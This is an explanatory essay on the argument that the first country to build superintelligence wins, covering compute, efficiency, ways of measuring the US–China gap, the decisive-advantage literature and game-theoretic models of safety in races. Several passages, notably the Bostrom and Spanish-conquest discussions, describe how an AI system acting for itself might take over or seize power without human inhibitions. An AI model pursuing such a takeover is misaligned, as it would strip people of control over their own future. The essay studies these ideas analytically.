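# Cheaper AI models, the US–China race, and the claim that the first to reach superintelligence wins

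## The race argument and the terms it uses

The race argument is the claim that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage over all others, and that the United States must therefore build it before China. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks; nobody has built it yet. American politicians, AI company executives and security analysts all make the argument. In September 2026, when a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, granted that AI needs some guardrails but called losing the edge to China a national security threat.

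In full, the argument is roughly that AI systems are taking over more and more of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Once they do most of it, each generation of systems will help to build the next and progress will accelerate, which writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. A country that enters this process slightly ahead could come out far ahead, with the equivalent of billions of scientists to put to work on weapons, hacking and industry. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the outcome to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of a hundred hours. He thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might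 be enough if the explosion is fast. Proponents add that the United States and its allies have most of the advanced chips needed, and that China's government wants the technology too and would use it to control its own people and dominate others. They conclude that the United States has to keep developing it.

That is a chain of five premises, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. Arrival: superintelligence may come soon, in years rather than decades.
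2. Advantage: the first country to have it gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.
3. Compute: who leads depends on computing power.
4. Rival: China is trying to get there first.
5. Speed: so moving fast matters more than moving carefully.

Advocates seldom argue for each link in the argument. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides it a little differently and finds that people usually debate whether America should race and leave the other assumptions in the background. He identifies one assumption missing from the list above, that American dominance would be a good thing. Cheap AI models bear on the compute premise, and explaining how requires some terms.

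### Models, compute and efficiency

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets the parameters through training, which means repeatedly feeding in data, measuring how far the output falls short of what it should be, and adjusting the parameters slightly. Running the model means using the finished parameters to produce answers. Training costs a lot and has to happen before anyone can use the model. Running it costs a little for each answer, so the total grows with use.

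Both take compute, the computing power of specialised chips. People count compute in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. In a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the number of steps is a one followed by 26 zeros. Compute for running models matters to the race argument as much as compute for training them, because a company that wants AI systems to do its research must run many copies at once. The analyst scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the same applies to countries, since in an all-out race more and better chips let a country run more copies and run them faster.

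Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses an invented example to explain how gains in efficiency lower costs. In it, a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%. An improvement in method that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. Effective compute combines hardware and method in one number. For example, 10^26 FLOP spent with methods four times as efficient as those of a reference date equals 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

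A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at a given time, so a model that qualifies today will be ordinary next year. Many companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work that produced them.

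In this debate, export controls are the US rules on which AI chips, memory and chip-making machines may reach China. They are meant to keep Chinese developers short of compute.

### What cheap models put in doubt

The compute premise has strong backing from people with a stake in it. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If that is right, the United States can protect its lead by controlling chips, but this won't work if a company with few chips can build a model as good as the best. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew public attention to this question with its models of December 2024 and January 2025.

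"Cheap" can mean that a model is cheap to train, to run or to buy. A low purchase price is not by itself evidence against the compute premise, because the seller may just be accepting a loss. Low training compute is evidence against it, and so is low running compute if the aim is to automate research.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance possible with a given amount of compute. The developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first. As methods improve, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the same improvements have taken the largest developer well past it. We should therefore expect cheap models to match last year's best model even if compute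 decides who leads. Amodei made a similar argument in response to the alarm over DeepSeek, saying that companies put their efficiency gains into smarter models and keep spending.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could draw level only if its methods were ten times as efficient and it kept the leader from learning them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls this unlikely because finding better methods takes many experiments, which need compute. Anthropic sells frontier models and lobbies for tighter export controls, so its confidence deserves less weight, but the mechanism is plausible. A follower can get around this obstacle by distilling the leader's models or by stealing its methods or weights. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal them unless American companies greatly improved their security.

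Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two versions of the premise: that compute decides who reaches superintelligence first, and that it decides how long everyone else takes to get there. Cheap models could make the second version false while the first remains true. Whether that would matter depends on the advantage premise, since a follower three months behind is harmless to the leader only if a three-month lead is enough to win.

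Even if the compute premise is entirely false, all the reasons for fearing a Chinese superintelligence still hold. The United States would lose the most convenient means of preventing one, and the argument for hurrying may become more urgent as China gets closer. This is why evidence of cheap models has changed the minds of so few people who already believed in the race.

### If another premise fails

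If superintelligence is decades away, or never comes, the United States and China are in a familiar kind of long economic and military competition. A few months of delay for safety testing would matter little. Export controls would also have to be judged differently, because China would have decades to build its own chip industry.

Without the advantage premise, being first still has some value but does not decide the outcome. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that superintelligence may come and doubts only that it would be decisive. Unless the advantage were immediate, the commentator argues, Chinese developers could follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Mateusz thinks that both countries might then end up worse off, with dangerous systems and a standoff like the nuclear one. He adds that an AI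 system might be able to wreck a civilisation without being able to put it reliably under one government's control. Doubts about the advantage premise therefore weaken the case for racing without changing the case for caution.

The premise that China is racing for superintelligence is often a forecast stated as a fact. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would follow "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to the technology, and argued that America should plan on the assumption that it would. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story may misrepresent China's aims. If China is not pursuing superintelligence, American companies are racing mainly one another, and America could slow down with little strategic loss. An American crash programme might also provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. The usual answer is that China would race whatever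 America did, which is possible but needs evidence about Chinese intentions.

The speed premise is really a conclusion, and it follows from the other four only if caution slows development enough to matter and whoever builds superintelligence first can control it. A winner that loses control of the system gains nothing from being first. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold American lead in compute. These are the blogger's rough figures, and they don't apply to a long pause by the United States alone.

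People who accept the rest of the argument also disagree on this point. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct", but he was looking for a way to slow down and keep the lead. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he was calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. He maintained that the United States would keep its lead if the slowdown were coordinated. Aschenbrenner wanted to move fast before the dangerous period, partly to build a lead large enough to allow a delay later, for instance of six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

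### Stating a gap in months

Analysts usually state the lead of one country's models over another's in months, but its size depends on which of two gaps they measure. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader's models were as capable as the follower's are now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 150 on some scale today and the follower's best scores 140. The leader has been gaining 20 points a year, so it passed 140 six months ago, and the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower is gaining only 10 points a year. It will need twelve months to reach 150, and the forward-looking gap is twelve months. In general, with steady rates,

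backward-looking gap = difference in score ÷ the leader's past rate of gain

forward-looking gap = difference in score ÷ the follower's future rate of gain

and the two agree only when the rates are equal. A follower gaining 30 points a year would need just four months. The difference is not confined to invented numbers: scaling01's preliminary estimates for a Chinese model of July 2026 came to about five months looking backward and eleven looking forward, with the eleven counted from the release of the American model to be matched.

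A figure in months with no label is normally backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure is a forecast that depends on uncertain assumptions about future chips, talent and methods. The backward-looking figure can mislead too. If the leader speeds up from 20 to 40 points a year and the follower stays six months behind, the gap in capability doubles from 10 points to 20 even though the gap in months stays the same. A lead in capability, rather than in months, would win a war. In an intelligence explosion this effect could be very large.

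Measuring the gap between leader and follower also involves some smaller problems. Companies release models at intervals, so the follower's score will usually fall between those of two of the leader's models. Counting from the weaker of those two models overstates the gap, and counting from the stronger understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines, which smooth over any sudden break. The gap also depends on whether models are dated from their first internal use or their announcement. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, about six weeks before the company announced it. The gap can also vary by subject, since a follower can match the leader in coding while being far behind in mathematics.

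### Three contests called a race

In the debate over AI, the word "race" covers at least three contests, and a country can lead in one while it trails in another. A gap measured in months therefore describes the countries' positions in only one contest.

The five premises describe the race to superintelligence. If the advantage premise is true, this race has a finish line, and coming second may be worth very little. Outsiders may not be able to tell who is leading, because a company can use its strongest system for its own research and sell a weaker one.

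Benchmark tables record the race to the best model on sale. This race has no finish line, and the order can change with any release. A company that holds back its strongest model will look slower than it is.

The race for the widest use of AI is about how many firms, public offices and armies use the technology, and whose models they build on. Price matters a great deal, as does the freedom to download and adapt a model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, thinks China could gain enormous leverage by making capable AI "cheap, open and ubiquitous" even while the United States leads at the frontier. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise urges Washington to prepare for a marathon of adoption rather than a sprint.

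Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races, including a race to the bottom. Anthropic counts four fronts and rejects the idea of a finish line, although it wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That kind of argument requires only that a lead stay useful while it lasts, not that it bring world domination. This weaker claim is easier to believe and justifies less haste.

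The distinction also removes some apparent disagreements. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, with less talk than in America of human-level AI as a turning point in history. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in the MyJoyOnline report that China "very much sees it as a race". Both can be right, because a government may badly want to lead in AI without pursuing superintelligence. Only pursuing superintelligence would make the rival premise true.

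Public argument rarely distinguishes between the contests. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, observe that people in Washington and Silicon Valley have asked who is winning after each major Chinese release since DeepSeek's. Liu and Widder regard the race as a story that both governments use to justify spending and restrictions, which then serve as proof that the race is real. Their evidence, a comparison of how officials and internet users talked about DeepSeek, cannot show whether superintelligence would confer an advantage. It is relevant to how quickly people treat a cheap model as settling the wrong contest. A free Chinese model with millions of downloads has won users, but downloads don't measure how close its developer is to superintelligence.

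## 1965 to 2019: the argument that the first superintelligence wins

The advantage premise grew out of an argument in the statistician Irving John Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one and start what he called an intelligence explosion. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In a 1959 report, excerpted in Stafforini's collection of quotations, he had already sketched the idea and written that the outcome might be utopia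 or the extermination of the human race.

Good did not say how fast machines would improve or why one country would lose to another, and the race argument needs both. A machine that can design its successor might take a week or ten years to do so, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good compared machines with people. If two countries built such machines at about the same time, the machines would outclass both populations, and neither country would necessarily dominate the other.

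Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea from Good to the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who popularised it in the 1990s, and then to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving system might take off within days or even hours. Vinge and Yudkowsky both influenced Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the missing parts of the argument.

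### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts with the rate, which he writes as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, the project's staff and outside researchers supply this effort. Later the system does some of the work itself, and at what Bostrom calls the crossover, it begins to contribute more than all the humans combined. After that, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is even faster, and if it rises steeply enough, growth slows despite the extra effort.

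Bostrom admitted that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves near the human level, but he judged a fast or medium-speed transition more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, part of researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments, and Grace did not think it worked.

In the second part of the argument, Bostrom compares the usual time lag between competitors with the length of the takeoff, his term for the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, a slow one lasts many years or decades, and a moderate one falls in between. To estimate the usual lag, he looked at six Cold War technologies. Very approximately, the second superpower was 49 months behind the first on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads.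 It was only one to four months behind on satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects.

If the takeoff lasts two weeks and the nearest rival is four months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If it lasts twenty years, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none need ever be far ahead. Bostrom works through a less obvious case in between, in which the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project takes nine months to get from the human level to the crossover, where the system begins to drive its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive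 strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlap for six months.

The lead has to last until then, and Bostrom gives reasons why it might and might not. Followers can copy the leader, spy on it, or be encouraged by seeing that something is possible. But a follower that is too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, and a strong leader might sabotage its competitors. A project run by an AI would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to recruit. Secret leads can exist even in pure mathematics. British government cryptographers had the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics discovered and published them.

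Bostrom thinks that human organisations often hold back from using an advantage, because they dislike gambling everything they have, obey rules that forbid certain acts, and cannot foresee what a seizure of power would lead to. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can disenfranchise the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. An AI system acting as a single agent would not have this problem, and might lack the other inhibitions too. A state would also be far more tempted to disarm all others if it could do so at the press of a button, killing nobody, than if it had to fight a nuclear war.

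The outcome would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a tyranny, a democracy, an AI system, or a set of global rules with effective means of enforcement. The term covers any arrangement that can solve the world's major coordination problems, so a singleton isn't necessarily bad.

Most of the inhibitions that Bostrom lists apply to governments, while most of his reasons for expecting a takeover apply to an AI system acting for itself. This difference matters to readers who take the book as support for a national race.

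### What a lead of months is worth

A little arithmetic shows why so much depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and the follower moves along the same path *L* months later. The leader is then always *L* ÷ *d* doublings ahead, so

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
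|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 | about 17 million |

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Two people can therefore agree on everything that has happened so far, including that America is six months ahead, and still disagree about whether the lead matters.

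The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If progress accelerates, the ratio depends on how many doublings the leader has made in the last *L* months, so a six-month lead can give almost no advantage at the start of a takeoff and an enormous one near the end. The largest entries in the table may also be unrealistic, because monthly doubling for two years would mean growth by a factor of 17 million, and limits on hardware, energy or ideas might stop that growth much earlier.

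A lead in capability also does not give a country an equal lead in power. The size of the lead depends on which measure is doubling, and people have used "capability" to mean test scores, effective compute and the amount of research a system can do. Sixty-four times as much research will not produce sixty-four times as many weapons if factories and physical experiments limit how fast weapons can be developed and built. A rival whose laboratories fall behind also still has its nuclear missiles. Pimpale mentions both objections and adds that a new weapon may fail when soldiers first use it.

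But small advantages have sometimes been enough. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which covers Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men with better technology brought down large empires. Others answered that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later replied that an AI system would have human allies too. The required ratio is hard to infer from history because technology was never the only difference between the two sides.

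### Hanson and Christiano: progress spreads

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated this argument in blog posts in late 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, held that progress comes from many small improvements, which many firms make and then sell to or copy from one another, so no single project can out-invent all the others for long. One project could get far ahead of the rest only if a single insight into the architecture, or overall design, of AI systems were worth more than everything else. Hanson thought this unlikely. Grace quotes him as saying that in his years in the field he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference", and in his experience most of the work was getting many details right.

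Yudkowsky answered that a system able to rewrite its own design would make its gains internally, faster than other firms could buy or copy them. Bostrom added that even a rival that watches the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach. Such a delay is plausible for a rival that has learned what the leader is doing and must rebuild it, but much less plausible for one that has stolen the finished program, since, as one of Grace's readers objected, the thief could just run it.

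Later history supports half of Hanson's case. One architecture, the transformer, did turn out to matter a great deal, and nearly all large language models now use it. But the Google researchers who invented it published it in 2017, so others could adopt it and Google gained no monopoly. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would happen if the inventors of a major insight kept it secret.

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. He wrote that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition, and that the group will usually earn more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar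 budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

One reader replied that taking over does not require outproducing the whole economy, because it might be enough to overpower the armies or to steal. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it plunder theirs. But he accepted that a very fast change would give a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

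Christiano's factor of 10,000 is a little over thirteen doublings. By the formula, at one doubling a year, the team would need a lead of thirteen years, which hardly any project in history has had. At one doubling a month, it would need thirteen months, which is well within Bostrom's range of lags. Christiano and Bostrom can reach opposite conclusions even if both are right about diffusion and lags, because they expect different speeds.

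The figure also implies that a country needs a much smaller lead than a company does. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would match everyone else combined if its output tripled while theirs stayed the same. That is about 1.6 doublings, or nineteen months' lead at a doubling a year. Matching the rest of the world's output is not the same as conquering the world, but Christiano's objection is still far weaker against governments than against start-ups. He later said so himself, according to Kokotajlo, who reports him saying that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

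Grace also objected that an AI system could do more work than all of humanity without giving anyone control, if its maker had sold copies to thousands of buyers with different aims. Most technologies have turned out this way. She added that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at about the same speed.

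### Kokotajlo's reply, and his correction

By 2019 many people who worried about AI had moved from Bostrom's picture to Christiano's, which they called slow or soft takeoff. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen gives Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, though Larsen considers it arbitrary. The test is whether the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The name "slow" can mislead, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the rate of recent decades. Christiano's slow takeoff is compatible with what Bostrom would call a medium one.

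Many in this camp inferred that no project could gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted their premise but disputed the inference. He started from Christiano's summary of the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that several times in the last three centuries, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft facing opponents thirty years older would be limited only by their ammunition. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough during a takeoff ten to a hundred times faster.

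Leads of that size are common, so the remaining question was whether a project could keep one. Kokotajlo offered a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use the published discoveries, but only the leader can use the leader's hoard. The leader can stay ahead by having the largest hoard, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries, and its lead grows if discoveries speed up further discovery. Leaks would slow that growth, but Kokotajlo saw no reason why spying should become ten times faster just because research had. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to test a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, which he attributed to the difficulty of sealing off a whole economy for decades. He estimated a chance of 30% or more that even a soft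 takeoff would give a single project the ability to take over the world.

Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument around January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead. If research everywhere then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and a lead of 300 ideas amounts to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

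Whether the leading project can keep its lead depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each project makes all its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks as they speed up. Holding a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

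Acceleration makes *d* smaller, but its effect on the ratio also depends on *L*. If the leader keeps its progress to itself, *L* stays fixed and the ratio rises sharply. If most progress is shared, *L* shrinks roughly in step with *d* and the ratio hardly changes. Secrecy therefore matters to the advantage premise about as much as speed does, and anything that helps followers learn from the leader, including publication, theft and distillation, weakens the premise.

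Kokotajlo still believed that a shorter lead suffices when progress is faster, and that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions. He guessed that having 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company that advantage. The review includes no calculation for that figure. This reduced the 2019 argument to a claim that a decisive advantage was possible, depending on how concentrated research became.

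### The American nuclear monopoly

The best-known case of one country alone holding a revolutionary weapon is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted 49 months. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike while the monopoly lasted. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin in 1948 and built its own bomb.

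Part of the explanation is that the monopoly was much weaker than it looks in hindsight, because the United States had not yet built a force around the bomb. *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, an article on the military news site Sandboxx, reports that a 1945 American study estimated that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs, and that a 1949 plan raised the requirement. The stockpile reached about 200 warheads in 1949, according to American Scientist, but the monopoly ended that year. Early on, bombers could reach Moscow only from bases in Britain or further east. The B-36, which had the range to fly from America, entered service in 1948 but was not fully operational until 1951. The Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for delivering the bombs, spent its first years without a clear doctrine for using them.

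The Soviet Union could also have hit back, since its very large army was within reach of western Europe. It had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the destruction of a few cities might not have made it surrender, and its troops might have marched west.

The other part is political. Pimpale writes that senior officers were among those who favoured preventive war, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953, when the Soviet arsenal was still small, recoiled at how many people such a war would kill. In 1946 the United States had tried to use its position more gently with the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and ended the monopoly by agreement. Stalin refused because he expected the Soviet side to be outvoted in the agency. Some historians,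 notably Gar Alperovitz, have argued that Truman bombed Japan partly to intimidate Moscow. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes that thesis as overstated and the atomic monopoly as a futile strategy. Futile may be too strong, since Soviet leaders feared the bomb and avoided open war over Berlin, but they did not submit to the United States.

America's atomic monopoly in the 1940s refutes the simple claim that whoever first has a revolutionary weapon will dominate the world. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which is about whether a leader could dominate and allows that it might choose not to. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might design better weapons and build the aircraft to carry them, so turning the invention into a military force might take less time than the years America needed. The main question is whether it could do this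 within a few months, and the 1940s provide no direct evidence on that.

The episode does show that a leader may not know how long its lead will last. American officials, officers and scientists worked hard to predict when another country would build a bomb, because many of their decisions depended on it. According to Asterisk, the Soviet test surprised everyone, including the people whose forecasts had been roughly right.

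## 2013 to 2023: models of what a race does to safety

Even if being first would be decisive, hurrying to get there may make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk mathematically, with teams that can gain speed by skipping precautions. Later researchers changed the model's assumptions one at a time, so one can see which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

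### The 2013 model

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and the losers' precautions do not change that chance. If the AI does not work as intended, there is a disaster.

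In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

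Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds times what that success is worth to the follower. Overtaking pays when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

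The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.4, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.3 to almost 0.4. If the margin Δ halves to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

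Both teams would be better off if both took complete precautions, with the leader getting 1 and the follower 0.5, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in the race. But if the leader took complete precautions, the follower could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8, and would get almost 0.8. The leader would respond by lowering its safety too, and so on until neither team could gain by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In this race to the bottom, each team cuts precautions because the other might.

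The score is capability minus safety, so the margin Δ measures the lead as a fraction of the time complete safety takes. If complete precautions take twelve months, a margin of 0.2 is a lead of 2.4 months. At *e* = 0.5 the leader can spend 4.8 months on precautions, twice its lead, because the follower also values safety and spends 2.4 months on it. At *e* = 1 the follower spends no time on precautions, and the leader can spend only 2.4 months. Better safety methods help as much as a longer lead does. If they cut the time for complete precautions to six months, the same 2.4-month lead is a margin of 0.4, and at *e* = 0.5 the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

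In this model, anything that narrows the leader's margin lowers safety, so a cheap AI model lowers safety to the extent that it brings the follower closer. An efficiency gain that reaches both teams equally may leave the margin unchanged. The model also gives an argument for export controls, since holding the follower back widens the margin, but safety rises only if the controls increase enmity by a smaller proportion. If the margin grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4.

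### More teams and more information

To calculate an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. They compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

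| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or enmity for any real race. The comparisons between them are the useful part.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, this is because adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two. With μ = 2, that gap is two thirds for two teams and one third for five. More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

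More surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close, which happens much more often than all the teams being weak. At lower values of μ and enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the table's third row.

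Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to their case of complete ignorance, because teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Companies now publish test results with most major releases, which is nearer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, although rivals still see each other's progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models that delay by making a firm's internal capabilities visible only after a deployment lag. A strong, cheap model from a follower can therefore lower the leader's safety by revealing that the follower is close, even if that has been true for some time.

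The 2013 model does not show that secrecy is good policy, because its teams choose only once and so have no use for information for checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found in a later model of two firms that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

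### If the better team can lose

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A leader ahead by 0.2 in score has a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/*e*), so the 2013 model is a special case of this one.

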